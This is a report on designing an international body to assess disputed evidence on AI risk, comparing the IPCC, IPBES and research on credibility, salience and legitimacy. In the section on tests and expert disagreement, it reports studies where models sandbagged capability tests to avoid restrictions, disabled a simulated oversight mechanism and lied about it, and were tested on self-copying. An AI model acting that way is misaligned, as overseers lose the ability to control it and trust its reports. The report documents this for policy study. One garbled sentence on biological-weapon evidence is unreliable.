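# Designing an international body to assess disputed evidence on AI risk

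## What an assessment body does and why AI evidence is hard to assess

A scientific assessment is a structured expert judgement of what existing evidence shows, written for decision-makers. An assessment body is a standing organisation that produces these assessments but does not regulate. Climate change has had one since 1988 and biodiversity since 2012. The UN General Assembly established one for artificial intelligence, a panel of 40 experts, in August 2025. A separate series of expert reports on AI, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, was already under way.

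Governments want such bodies because few can assess the evidence alone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel, 2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models. A minister in such a country may see a company's announcement, an alarming laboratory experiment and reassuring employment data in the same week, and have hardly any staff who can weigh them against each other.

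### Assessment, research, testing and regulation

One worry about AI, which specialists call loss of control, is that systems might come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Several kinds of work are relevant to this worry.

Research produces new evidence. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave software tasks to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. It measured each task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it, and found that the length of the tasks leading agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

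Model testing examines particular systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the steps a model would need to copy itself onto new computers. Both did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently on the other steps.

Regulation creates duties. For example, providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, whatever scientists conclude about loss of control.

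Assessment weighs the research and the test results together. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on both the METR trend and the British tests, and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It included no experiments of its own and imposed no duties. There is a case for keeping assessment separate from testing and rule-making, because a body that ran its own tests would later have to judge them, and one that wrote rules would give companies and governments a strong reason to fight over its findings.

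Scholars of science advice commonly judge assessments by three attributes. Credibility is whether the relevant audiences think the evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound. Salience is whether the assessment answers a question decision makers have, in time for them to use it. A credible report lacks salience if it arrives a month after the vote it was meant to inform. Legitimacy is whether those affected think the process was fair and took account of their interests and views.

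### The existing bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its volunteer scientists produced six full assessments of climate research between 1990 and 2023, and governments approve each summary line by line.

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012. It publishes assessments of particular subjects, such as pollination or invasive species, when its members request them, and it issued a global assessment in 2019. Its roughly 150 member governments meet every one to two years.

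The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must submit an annual report to the General Assembly and can issue thematic briefs (short assessments of one subject) between reports. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The next report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

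The idea of an "IPCC for AI" circulated well before either AI effort had published anything. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined a Commission on Frontier AI modeled on the IPCC and IPBES. Its co-authors included Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Ho and colleagues were lukewarm about their own proposal because, they wrote, research on advanced AI risk was thin and AI had no established discipline comparable to climate science to shield experts from political pressure. They suspected that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that looser, faster advisory panels might work better.

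### What the tests measure

Much of the evidence that reaches these bodies consists of test results for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is any structured attempt to find out what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare models. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions, the best models now answer around 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

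Scores like these establish that capabilities have risen fast, but they are a poorer guide to risk, for reasons the UN Panel sets out. The answers may have been in a model's training data. Once the leading models all score near 100%, a benchmark can no longer show which of them is more capable. A model with a good score may also still make a bad product. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

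Tests can also understate what a model can do. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested. In several experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability evaluations after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. The test results available to an assessor may therefore overstate how useful a system is and understate how dangerous it could be.

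### Experts read the same evidence differently

Better tests would not end the argument. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when questioned, made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues add that models showing such behaviour usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and that laboratory behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

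Some experts see this as an early form of something that could become catastrophic, and a number of them consider human extinction plausible. Others find that implausible, arguing either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how much access and authority people will give them. Experiments on today's models can make these forecasts more or less likely, but can't settle them.

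Forecasts of how far AI research will be automated are the most useful disagreement to examine, because more evidence can be gathered on it. The UN Panel reports that AI agents beat human researchers on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, when tasks take up to two hours, but that the agents' success rate falls on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats these results as a lower bound because models have improved since the tests. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI progress, and the panel warns that this would make loss of control more likely.

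Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, draw different conclusions from similar facts. Writing in November 2026, they call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they point out that most tests of that automation use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They also expect the pace of society's transformation to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Two of the three made a version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay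 for the Knight First Amendment Institute that classed AI with electricity and the internet.

People on both sides of this disagreement have worked together. Kapoor and Bommasani belonged to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. The disagreement is narrower than the labels suggest, and part of it can be tested. If agents in the next few model generations produce research that reviewers accept, the chasm is closing.

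The argument from slow institutions is harder to weigh. It is strong on the economy, where hospitals, courts and firms take years to reorganise, but weaker on loss of control, because a company can give an agent access to its own computing clusters without waiting for the rest of society. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this objection. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they want society to have defences that do not depend on every model behaving well.

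Economists are no closer to agreement. In the UN Panel's survey, cautious forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity at less than 1% over ten years, while others put the increase in output at 5% to 7%. In one large survey of economists and AI specialists, most of the disagreement remained even when respondents considered the same scenario for AI's capabilities. They differed over how labour markets would absorb the technology.

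### Companies hold much of the best evidence

Climate assessors mostly read published science. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Nobody could produce an equivalent assessment of frontier AI from public documents. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and only the developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems they encountered and how their models performed on internal tests. The leading companies also use internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

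Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues calculate that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate. Governments get some access, but the UN Panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, and that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own products.

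Some of this secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping models secure. It can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Secrecy creates a selection problem for the assessor, because a missing report of dangerous behaviour may mean that the behaviour is rare, that nobody looked, or that somebody looked and did not publish the result. Evidence is also missing on less extreme risks. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and findings on loneliness and dependence remain mixed, in part because researchers have little access to real conversations.

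Openly downloadable models help because any laboratory can examine them, but they do not show what happens inside the companies that keep their most advanced systems closed.

### Capabilities change between the cut-off and the reader

Every assessment has an evidence cut-off, the date after which its writers consider no new evidence. The second International AI Safety Report covered work published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026, which is quick for a document with over 100 contributors. On cyberattacks, it could cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

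By April the evidence had changed. Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April with the help of advanced models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The UN Panel included both findings in July. A minister who relied on the February report in May would have missed them, though the report's writers had made no mistake.

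METR estimates that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. At those rates, it grows roughly three and a half to six times in the year after an evidence cut-off. A finding about what AI agents cannot do may therefore be false by the next edition, while a six-year-old finding about sea-level rise may only need refining.

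Some evidence ages more slowly. The UN Panel cites studies in which the gap between AI's performance in dominant and underrepresented languages has not narrowed, and the concentration of computing power in a few countries will not disappear within a few months. An assessment body could reasonably update different findings on different schedules. The United Nations has described its panel as "designed to move with the technology" through thematic briefs.

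### The evidence dilemma

Both 2026 reports describe the same dilemma for governments, which arises because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects comes slowly. Bengio and colleagues give equal weight to two risks. Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The UN Panel puts more emphasis on the second risk, warning that "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" to make the decisions that need it.

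Biological weapons are the clearest case so far. In 2025 several developers tested new models and could not rule out that these might meaningfully help novices build such weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. They acted without proof, because the tests had not established that a novice would succeed. In July 2026 the UN Panel still listed the extent of the risk among the questions it could not answer with confidence. It would be absurd to insist on conclusive evidence, since that would be an attack. But if failure to rule out harm were always enough, governments could justify restricting almost any capable model.

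Governments must make that choice themselves, but an assessment body can tell them how strong the evidence is today, which missing data would change the judgement and how soon those data might arrive. The UN Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to harder tests that resemble real work, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and the tracking of systems after release through usage data and incident reports. Such tracking shortens the wait for evidence, but it begins only once a model has users, so it involves some exposure to the risk.

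## Credibility, salience and legitimacy: the research and its limits

The idea that an assessment must be credible, salient and legitimate grew out of narrower research on how scientists persuade others that their work is science and a rival's is not.

### Drawing the line around science

Philosophers had long looked for a property that sets science apart. Karl Popper proposed that data must be able, in principle, to refute a scientific theory. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) asked a more practical question: where do scientists themselves draw the line when jobs, authority or independence depend on it? In this activity, which he called boundary-work, scientists credit science with selected characteristics so that the public sees it as better than some competing activity.

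His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, when paid posts for scientists were scarce. Tyndall's rivals were the clergy and engineers. The clergy still had great authority over explanations of nature, and the state called national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Tyndall backed an experiment that would have compared death rates in one hospital before and after the nation prayed for it, but nobody ran it. Engineers were rivals because many Britons thought self-taught craftsmen had built the steam engine and the telegraph without help from science. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and pure when he argued against the engineers.

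Gieryn concluded that "science" is no single thing, and that scientists redraw its boundaries to suit whoever they are arguing against. He found similar tactics in an Edinburgh dispute over phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, and in a 1982 US National Academy of Sciences report on scientific communication and national security.

An AI assessment body does boundary-work whenever it decides what to admit as evidence. If it excludes unpublished company tests for lacking peer review, it keeps out some marketing but also much of what is known about the newest models. A forecaster's estimate of extinction risk raises the same difficulty. There are good arguments both for admitting such evidence and for excluding it, and someone gains or loses authority either way.

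### Organisations that answer to both sides

A boundary between science and politics that shifts with people's interests is easy to abuse, so researchers began to study what keeps it stable in practice. In *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, Guston (1999) combined boundary-work with principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal, such as a government, pays an agent, such as a laboratory, for work that the principal lacks the expertise to check.

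Guston studied the Office of Technology Transfer at the US National Institutes of Health, which helps government scientists patent inventions and license them to companies. Politicians wanted evidence that public research produced benefits, while scientists wanted help getting discoveries into use without politicians managing their laboratories. Patents and licences suited both groups, since politicians could count them as a measure of productivity and scientists could use them to claim credit or earn money. *From science to policy through transdisciplinary research* (Pohl, 2008) summarises the finding that such an organisation lets information cross the boundary between science and politics while stabilising that boundary.

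Guston called these bodies boundary organizations and gave three criteria for recognising one:

- It has separate lines of accountability to politics and to science.
- People from both sides take part, along with professionals who mediate between them.
- It gives them the opportunity to make and use boundary objects, meaning things that each side can use for its own purposes. The patent is one, and an assessment report can be another.

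The most important criterion is accountability to both scientists and politicians. A director has little reason to defend an awkward finding if only politicians can dismiss them, or to ask what ministers need if accountable only to scientists. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, applied the concept of a boundary organisation to five candidates. They still treated it as a hypothesis that such bodies make it easier to move useful knowledge into policy, which is the concept's main promise.

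### What makes knowledge lead to action

Guston then joined David Cash, William Clark and others in studying why some research changes decisions while equally good research does not. Their article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), proposed that knowledge is more likely to lead to action when those who manage the boundary make it credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. A later paper on eruption warnings, *Volcano alert level systems*, says the article drew on more than 30 case studies.

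A companion working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), gives more detail. It draws on a literature review, workshops with scientists and decision-makers, and a comparison of cases in four areas.

The most detailed case is about groundwater in the US Great Plains, where farmers were pumping the High Plains Aquifer unsustainably. In southwest Nebraska, the manager of a local water district and a county agricultural adviser brought people together to build a computer model of the aquifer. Farmers and state officials chose the questions, such as what effect a cap on pumping or a switch from corn to wheat would have. Federal geologists supplied the modelling and peer review, and local technicians measured the wells. As go-betweens, the manager answered to a locally elected board and to state law, and the adviser answered to a county board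 and to the state university. Several Texas districts over the same aquifer had no such links. By the late 1990s, their managers were ready to regulate pumping but had no model they could use to convince voters.

Cash and colleagues compared two forecasting systems for El Niño, the Pacific climate pattern that brings drought to some regions and floods to others. A centre for the US-affiliated Pacific islands, founded in 1994, met regularly with water managers and used their local data, so it could forecast the flow of a particular stream. Southern Africa had no equivalent centre. An institute in New York tried to fill the gap but struggled as an outsider, and farmers received forecasts late and did not know how to read them.

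Crop breeders at an international maize and wheat centre kept farmers out of their trials to protect experimental standards. Their science was credible, but the crops often lacked the taste or storage life that farmers wanted.

The cod fisheries of Atlantic Canada are the closest parallel to AI because the fishing industry held much of the evidence. Before the stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, government scientists estimated cod numbers partly from the offshore fleet's catches, which suggested a healthy stock. Inshore fishers were catching less and less, but the assessment had no way to include their observations. The fishers attacked the assessment as unfair, and leaving out their observations also made it less accurate.

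The 2003 article used cases like these to identify three functions that somebody has to perform. Communication means two-way contact from the start of the work, as in the Pacific centre's meetings. Translation means making each side's terms understandable to the other, which the southern African forecasters found hard to do with probabilities. Mediation means dealing with conflicts of interest that better wording can't remove. The Nebraska go-betweens mediated when they let farmers set the questions but left scientists in control of the research.

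### How much the cases can support

The evidence is mostly qualitative and drawn from single cases, with few comparisons. The best comparisons are of Nebraska with Texas and of the Pacific with southern Africa, but the places in each pair differ in many ways besides the presence of a go-between. The Pacific centre, for example, had the support of American agencies and universities. For the most part, the same researchers judged in retrospect both whether an effort had the three attributes and whether it worked. Cash and colleagues acknowledged these limits, describing their organisational lessons as hypotheses and saying they had found no formula for balancing the attributes. The crop-breeding reforms were too recent to judge.

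The closest thing to a before-and-after test also comes from Canada. After the inshore fishers' criticism, the fisheries department opened its assessments to more groups, and preliminary interviews suggested that both credibility and legitimacy had improved. The interviews measured perceptions, so they cannot show whether the fish counts became more accurate.

Case studies of this kind are better evidence of how a body can fail than of what will make one succeed. A single clear failure, such as the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the mid-1990s, is enough to refute the belief that good science is sufficient. Some of the world's most renowned biodiversity scientists wrote it, but the governments it was meant for largely ignored it because it dealt with questions that did not interest them. However many such cases a designer studied, they could not use them to estimate how much an extra month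 of consultation would increase a body's influence.

### Why the attributes conflict

People on different sides of a boundary judge the same act differently. When officials help to choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but an outside scientist may suspect that politics has shaped the result. Isolating the scientists from officials removes that suspicion but makes the answers much less useful. In the Great Plains, state officials could find a state geological survey credible because it was peer-reviewed, while landowners who thought its geologists did not understand local conditions did not.

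Cash and colleagues add that a report is likely to fail if it falls below a threshold on any one attribute, however well it does on the other two. These thresholds vary with the issue and over time. A designer therefore does better to avoid a serious weakness with any important audience than to perfect a single attribute.

The table applies this reasoning to four choices that the founders of an AI assessment body face. "Up" and "down" describe the likely change in how each audience sees the body.

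| Design choice | Credibility | Salience | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating scientists employed by AI companies | Up for readers who value first-hand knowledge of the models; down for those who expect employees to protect their employer | Up for officials who need to know about systems still in development | Up for companies; down for civil society groups and for countries with no large AI company |
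| Letting governments approve the text | Down for scientists and journalists, who see a negotiated document | Up for diplomats, who can cite it in talks; down for officials who need a quick or blunt answer | Up for governments in the room; down for groups without a vote |
| Shortening review | Down for specialists, and for everyone if an error gets through | Up for officials with a fixed decision date | Down for small delegations and organisations that need time to comment |
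| Widening membership | Up for readers whose region or discipline was missing; down for specialists who think geography outweighed expertise | Up for governments whose problems now get attention; down for those who wanted a narrow technical answer | Up for previously excluded countries; down for anyone who objects to particular newcomers |

The table row on government approval has the most history behind it. According to Compagnon and Cramer (2016), in *The IPCC Experience and Lessons for IPBES*, climate negotiators accept IPCC assessments as a basis for policy because the IPCC is intergovernmental. That status has at times damaged its credibility, since many people regard the summaries as political bargains. Participants in a study by Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013), *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, said that veto rights can win governments' support but also let vested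 interests block progress.

The usual cautionary example about review is the IPCC's 2007 statement that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was unfounded, and the panel's opponents used it against the panel for years. The mistake got through even though the IPCC did not work hastily, so careful checking of the most important claims may protect a report better than a long timetable.

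Wider membership is the choice most likely to raise credibility, salience and legitimacy. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries questioned the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Including such scientists can add missing knowledge, make the questions more relevant and make the process fairer. The row on company scientists has the weakest support because it extrapolates from research on fishers and farmers to firms, which have far more money and control over the evidence.

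### Whether these are the right attributes

Heink and colleagues argued in 2015 that the three attributes are hard to measure and overlap. The original definitions support this. Most readers cannot check a technical finding, so by Cash and colleagues' own account they judge its credibility by who took part and how the process was run. They judge legitimacy in much the same way. If no African scientist worked on a report, a reader in Nairobi might doubt its accuracy, its fairness or both, and it would be hard to separate the two with a questionnaire.

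A designer can tolerate some overlap between the categories if they still lead to different remedies. Suppose a delegate complains that a report ignored their country's data. If adding the data would settle the matter, the problem was credibility. If the delegate would still object because nobody had consulted their government, the problem was legitimacy. Overlapping categories are good enough for sorting complaints but much less suitable for scoring a body, which requires separate measures for each audience.

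The attributes may also reflect scientists' concerns more than policymakers'. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* (Dunn and Laing, 2017) draws on more than seventy interviews with policymakers in urban water management. These officials mostly wanted research that applied to their problem, covered it comprehensively, arrived on time and was easy to access and use. They gave much lower priority to credibility and legitimacy.

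Tangney (2017), in *What use is CRELE?*, replied that a framework should not be judged by interviews alone, and that the three attributes, though flawed, point to the right priorities for using evidence in public decisions. This seems right, within limits, because an official may prefer a convenient report to the sound one that the public has good reason to want.

A simpler explanation for the interviews may be that water managers can take the quality of engineering research for granted, and people rarely mention a standard that the research already meets. But this explanation could be used to defend the theory against almost any interview result. It is also more plausible for a city water department than for a global AI panel, where companies and rival governments have strong reasons to dispute the findings and the process. Dunn and Laing's list remains useful for such a panel because it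 breaks salience into parts that an editor can check before publication.

### More trade-offs than three attributes suggest

Sarkki and colleagues asked people with long experience of biodiversity assessments for stories about what had succeeded and failed. They found four recurring tensions, including several that a designer would not think of by considering only credibility, salience and legitimacy.

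People's time runs short first. Universities reward publications, not assessments, and officials may find it hard to get permission to travel to long meetings about science. An interviewee recalled that contributors to Britain's two-year national ecosystem assessment were exhausted after 13 months.

Keeping a message clear can conflict with reporting uncertainty honestly. A scientist who worked on the third Global Biodiversity Outlook, a UN report, said its summary left out uncertainties about extinction rates that the scientists considered among their key findings. Delegates found the plain message about tipping points easier to grasp. But a policymaker in the study disagreed that officials can't deal with ambiguity, and argued that when a finding is presented as absolute truth, officials can only obey it or ignore it, and they often ignore it.

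Working faster can reduce quality, as in the table's row on review. Answering governments' questions can also conflict with raising new ones. A body that works only on request may miss an emerging danger, but if it sets its own agenda, nobody may feel obliged to read its reports. Governments had not asked for the third Global Biodiversity Outlook, and one interviewee thought this made it easy for them to set the report aside.

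The evidence comes from two workshops of 11 people each and eight interviews, seven of them with scientists, so it identifies tensions to watch for but does not show how common they are. It also doesn't overturn the original scheme, since Sarkki and colleagues explain each tension through the same three attributes (they call salience "relevance"), and they think most of the tensions can be eased. Money and recognition help with the shortage of time, and early contact with officials helps with deadlines. In *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy* (2015), Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues added a fourth attribute to capture how relations between scientists and policymakers change over repeated exchanges.

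Biodiversity assessors who know the date of a treaty meeting can start early and finish on time. This works less well for AI assessors because, even if they finish on time, part of their evidence may be out of date by the day of the meeting.

### Whether there is a neutral line to manage

Sheila Jasanoff and other scholars who study science as a social institution make a more radical criticism. They argue that science and political order shape each other, a process they call co-production. Governments influence which research gets done, its findings justify some policies and institutions over others, and those institutions influence further research. If so, there is no pre-existing boundary between science and politics for an organisation to maintain.

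The goal of limiting global warming to 2°C illustrates their point, because it is a political choice that acquired the authority of a scientific result. Compagnon and Cramer trace it to a decision the European Union took in 1996 and note that the IPCC never recommended it, though people often present it as an IPCC finding. Climate science describes damage that grows as temperatures rise, with no safe limit at two degrees.

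Wiegleb and Bruns (2022), in *Working the boundary*, make a similar case about IPBES, whose rules call for objective, policy-neutral assessments. They studied its 2016 to 2019 global assessment and concluded that the ideal of neutrality concealed unequal power between member states over what counted as knowledge. Silke Beck and colleagues found that the IPCC's reforms after the glacier error improved its procedures but left open whom it should answer to and whom it represents.

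An AI body would still have to make value judgments if it excluded politicians. Someone has to decide whether the first chapter of its report covers loss of control, job losses or the concentration of computing power, and test results cannot determine the order.

The best reply is that a line between science and nonscience can be a human invention and still be useful. In a 2001 passage reproduced in the online collection STS Infrastructures, Guston accepted that there is "no unbridgeable chasm between science and nonscience" and asked what could stabilise the distinction anyway. Pohl reports that Jasanoff herself considers drawing boundaries indispensable in environmental policy, because decisions under uncertainty could otherwise stall completely. For example, a rule that governments may query a sentence but not rewrite it is a convention, but it still protects the scientists who wrote the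 sentence.

The critics make a stronger case about presentation. A body that calls its boundary neutral gives outsiders no way to challenge where that boundary is drawn. Wiegleb and Bruns want more inclusive and transparent practices. For an AI body, that could mean publishing who chose the questions, what evidence the experts excluded and which changes governments requested.

Compagnon and Cramer doubt that the IPCC deserves the label "boundary organization", since governments elect its leadership, set the scope of its reports and approve their summaries. They consider the climate treaty's scientific advisory committee a better candidate because it turns findings into policy advice and brings scientists together with officials. An AI panel accountable only to governments would also fail Guston's accountability test, even if its scientists were eminent.

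## How the biodiversity platform was built and what strained it

When governments began discussing a scientific body for biodiversity in 2005, they could have copied the IPCC, which had existed for 16 years. They took seven years to found IPBES because they disagreed about whether they needed a new body, whom it should serve and how much control they would keep.

### From Paris to Panama

In January 2005 scientists and officials met in Paris for a conference on biodiversity, science and governance. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a study of the world's ecosystems by more than 1,360 experts, was nearing its end, and the participants had to decide what should follow it. President Jacques Chirac called for an equivalent of the IPCC. The conference was more cautious and proposed a consultation on whether the world needed an international mechanism of scientific expertise on biodiversity,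 and in what form.

The consultation ran until November 2007 with French support, and participants at its regional meetings reached very different conclusions. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Ad hoc Intergovernmental and Multi-Stakeholder Meeting on an Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (2008), one of a series of reports on UN environmental talks, North American participants could not agree that a new mechanism was necessary, while most African participants thought it was. Participants at the Asian meeting wanted an independent intergovernmental panel. Those at the Pacific meeting wanted civil society to run the body, with Indigenous and business representatives helping to govern it. The steering committee did not recommend a new institution, but asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to bring governments together.

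Governments met in Putrajaya, Malaysia, in November 2008, still divided over whether to create a new body. A UNEP official argued that the Millennium Assessment's limited effect on policy showed the need for a new link between scientists and policymakers. China replied that governments could make better use of existing mechanisms, and that the IPCC was a poor comparison because most action on biodiversity is national or local. Brazil and Colombia wanted any new body to be part of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main biodiversity treaty. The European Union, Mexico and others wanted it to be separate so that it could serve the other biodiversity treaties too.

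Governments also disagreed about what the body was for. Many rich countries wanted assessments and early warnings. Most delegates from developing countries thought the biggest gap was their countries' lack of scientific capacity, and Brazil wanted training courses and scholarships to be central to the body's work. The United States opposed making capacity building a core component. The delegates could not settle this, so they asked UNEP to analyse the gaps in existing arrangements.

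By the next meeting, in Nairobi in October 2009, UNEP had done the analysis and most delegates supported a new body, but they now argued about the phrase "scientific independence". Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Ad hoc Intergovernmental and Multi-stakeholder Meeting on an Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (2009) reports that Malaysia, Iran and Brazil asked how anyone would determine whether science was independent. Canada answered that independence meant open and transparent peer review. A representative of the scientific committees of the treaty on trade in endangered species suggested "relevant, legitimate and credible science" instead. Cash and colleagues had proposed these three attributes, which served here as a way to avoid a political dispute.

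Governments made the main decisions in Busan, South Korea, in June 2010. The table draws on Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Ad Hoc Intergovernmental and Multi-stakeholder Meeting on an Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (2010).

| Question | Main positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request an assessment? | Mexico, South Africa, Norway and Japan would also have accepted requests from scientific organisations, NGOs and companies. Brazil, China and Iran preferred to channel requests through biodiversity treaties. | Governments' requests come first, including those sent through treaties. Others may contribute suggestions. |
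| Who may raise a new danger? | Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States wanted the text to mention "emerging" issues. Brazil, China, Iran and Indonesia objected, and Iran warned of political subjectivity. | Scientists may identify new topics, but the Plenary decides whether to take them up. |
| How do governments decide? | Brazil, China, Colombia and Iran wanted to require consensus on matters of substance. Others wanted to leave the details until later. | Consensus "in general". |
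| One governing body under the Plenary, or two? | Brazil, Mexico and India wanted a scientific panel separate from the executive board. International science organisations thought a single body would be more efficient. | Left open. The platform later got two. |
| Who pays? | Brazil, India and South Africa wanted fixed contributions, which are more predictable. The European Union, the United States and Mexico refused. | Voluntary contributions to a trust fund. |

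Delegates also agreed that the platform would support capacity building and encourage new research but not carry it out. Cuba and Nicaragua objected to creating the platform, but the meeting noted their objections and went ahead.

In December 2010 the UN General Assembly asked UNEP to convene a plenary to work out the institutional details. This took two more sessions. At the second, in Panama City in April 2012, 94 governments founded IPBES and chose Bonn for its secretariat.

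Some of the delay was procedural, because the Putrajaya meeting could only consult and its results had to go through UNEP's governing council before governments met again. The biodiversity treaties also had their own scientific committees, whose role a new body might duplicate. Some governments were also reluctant to give up control. Compagnon and Cramer note that some of the countries richest in species were sceptical of having a platform at all. They attribute the similarities between IPBES and the IPCC to governments' wish to keep some control over assessments that could have far-reaching consequences.

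The long negotiation gave the main objectors something they wanted. Developing countries got capacity building, and countries worried about unwelcome topics got a Plenary that could reject those topics. We cannot know whether a faster process would have attracted fewer members, but the long negotiation delayed the platform's first assessments, including one on pollinators, until February 2016, eleven years after the Paris conference.

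### Who does what

The Plenary of member governments decides the work programme, provides the money and approves the reports. The Bureau, with two members from each of the five UN regions, oversees administration. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel has 25 members who serve three-year terms and oversee the scientific work, including the selection of authors. The secretariat, which UNEP hosts, had grown to about 20 people by 2024.

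Wiegleb and Bruns interviewed 23 people involved in the 2019 global assessment and describe how the platform's bodies divide responsibility for credibility, relevance and legitimacy. Credibility is protected by the expert panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity. Interviewees described them as representing science, not their countries. Governments take part through the Plenary to make the work relevant and legitimate. They choose the topics, comment on drafts and negotiate the summary for policymakers line by line. The Bureau mainly supports legitimacy. Its members are often academics, but they look after member states' political interests. No body has special responsibility for delivering a report in time for a decision, but the Plenary has asked the Bureau to consider assessment timetables when it sets meeting dates, so that treaty bodies can use the results.

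This division is weaker than it looks because the Plenary elects the expert panel. The panel's members may act independently, but they are not formally accountable to the scientific community, and Guston considered that accountability essential to a boundary organization.

The Busan agreement gave the platform four functions: assessing knowledge, encouraging new research, supporting policy with tools and methods, and building capacity. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day* (2026) gives a slightly different list, which combines knowledge with capacity building and adds communication. Assessment is only one of the four functions in both lists. Work on the others includes training workshops for early-career fellows, meetings with research funders and help for countries that want to set up their own platforms. These activities give countries with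 few scientists a reason to take part, but they draw on the same small secretariat and trust fund as the assessments.

### Ecosystem services or nature's contributions

Some members disliked the term "ecosystem services" in the platform's full name. It means the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as clean water, pollination and protection from floods. The Millennium Assessment had made the term popular, and supporters valued it because it helped them explain to economic ministries why forests and wetlands mattered to their work. Critics, notably Bolivia, objected that the term treated nature as a supplier to people and made it easier to put a price on nature. Many Indigenous peoples see the Earth as a mother or as kin, so to them "services" misdescribes people's relationship with nature.

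In December 2013 the Plenary adopted a conceptual framework that tried to accommodate both sides by listing their different terms under broad headings. "Nature" included biodiversity and ecosystems for scientists, and Mother Earth for those who prefer that term. "Nature's benefits to people" included both ecosystem goods and services and nature's gifts. The framework is a good example of a boundary object, because an ecologist and a Bolivian diplomat could use the same diagram without agreeing on what a forest is.

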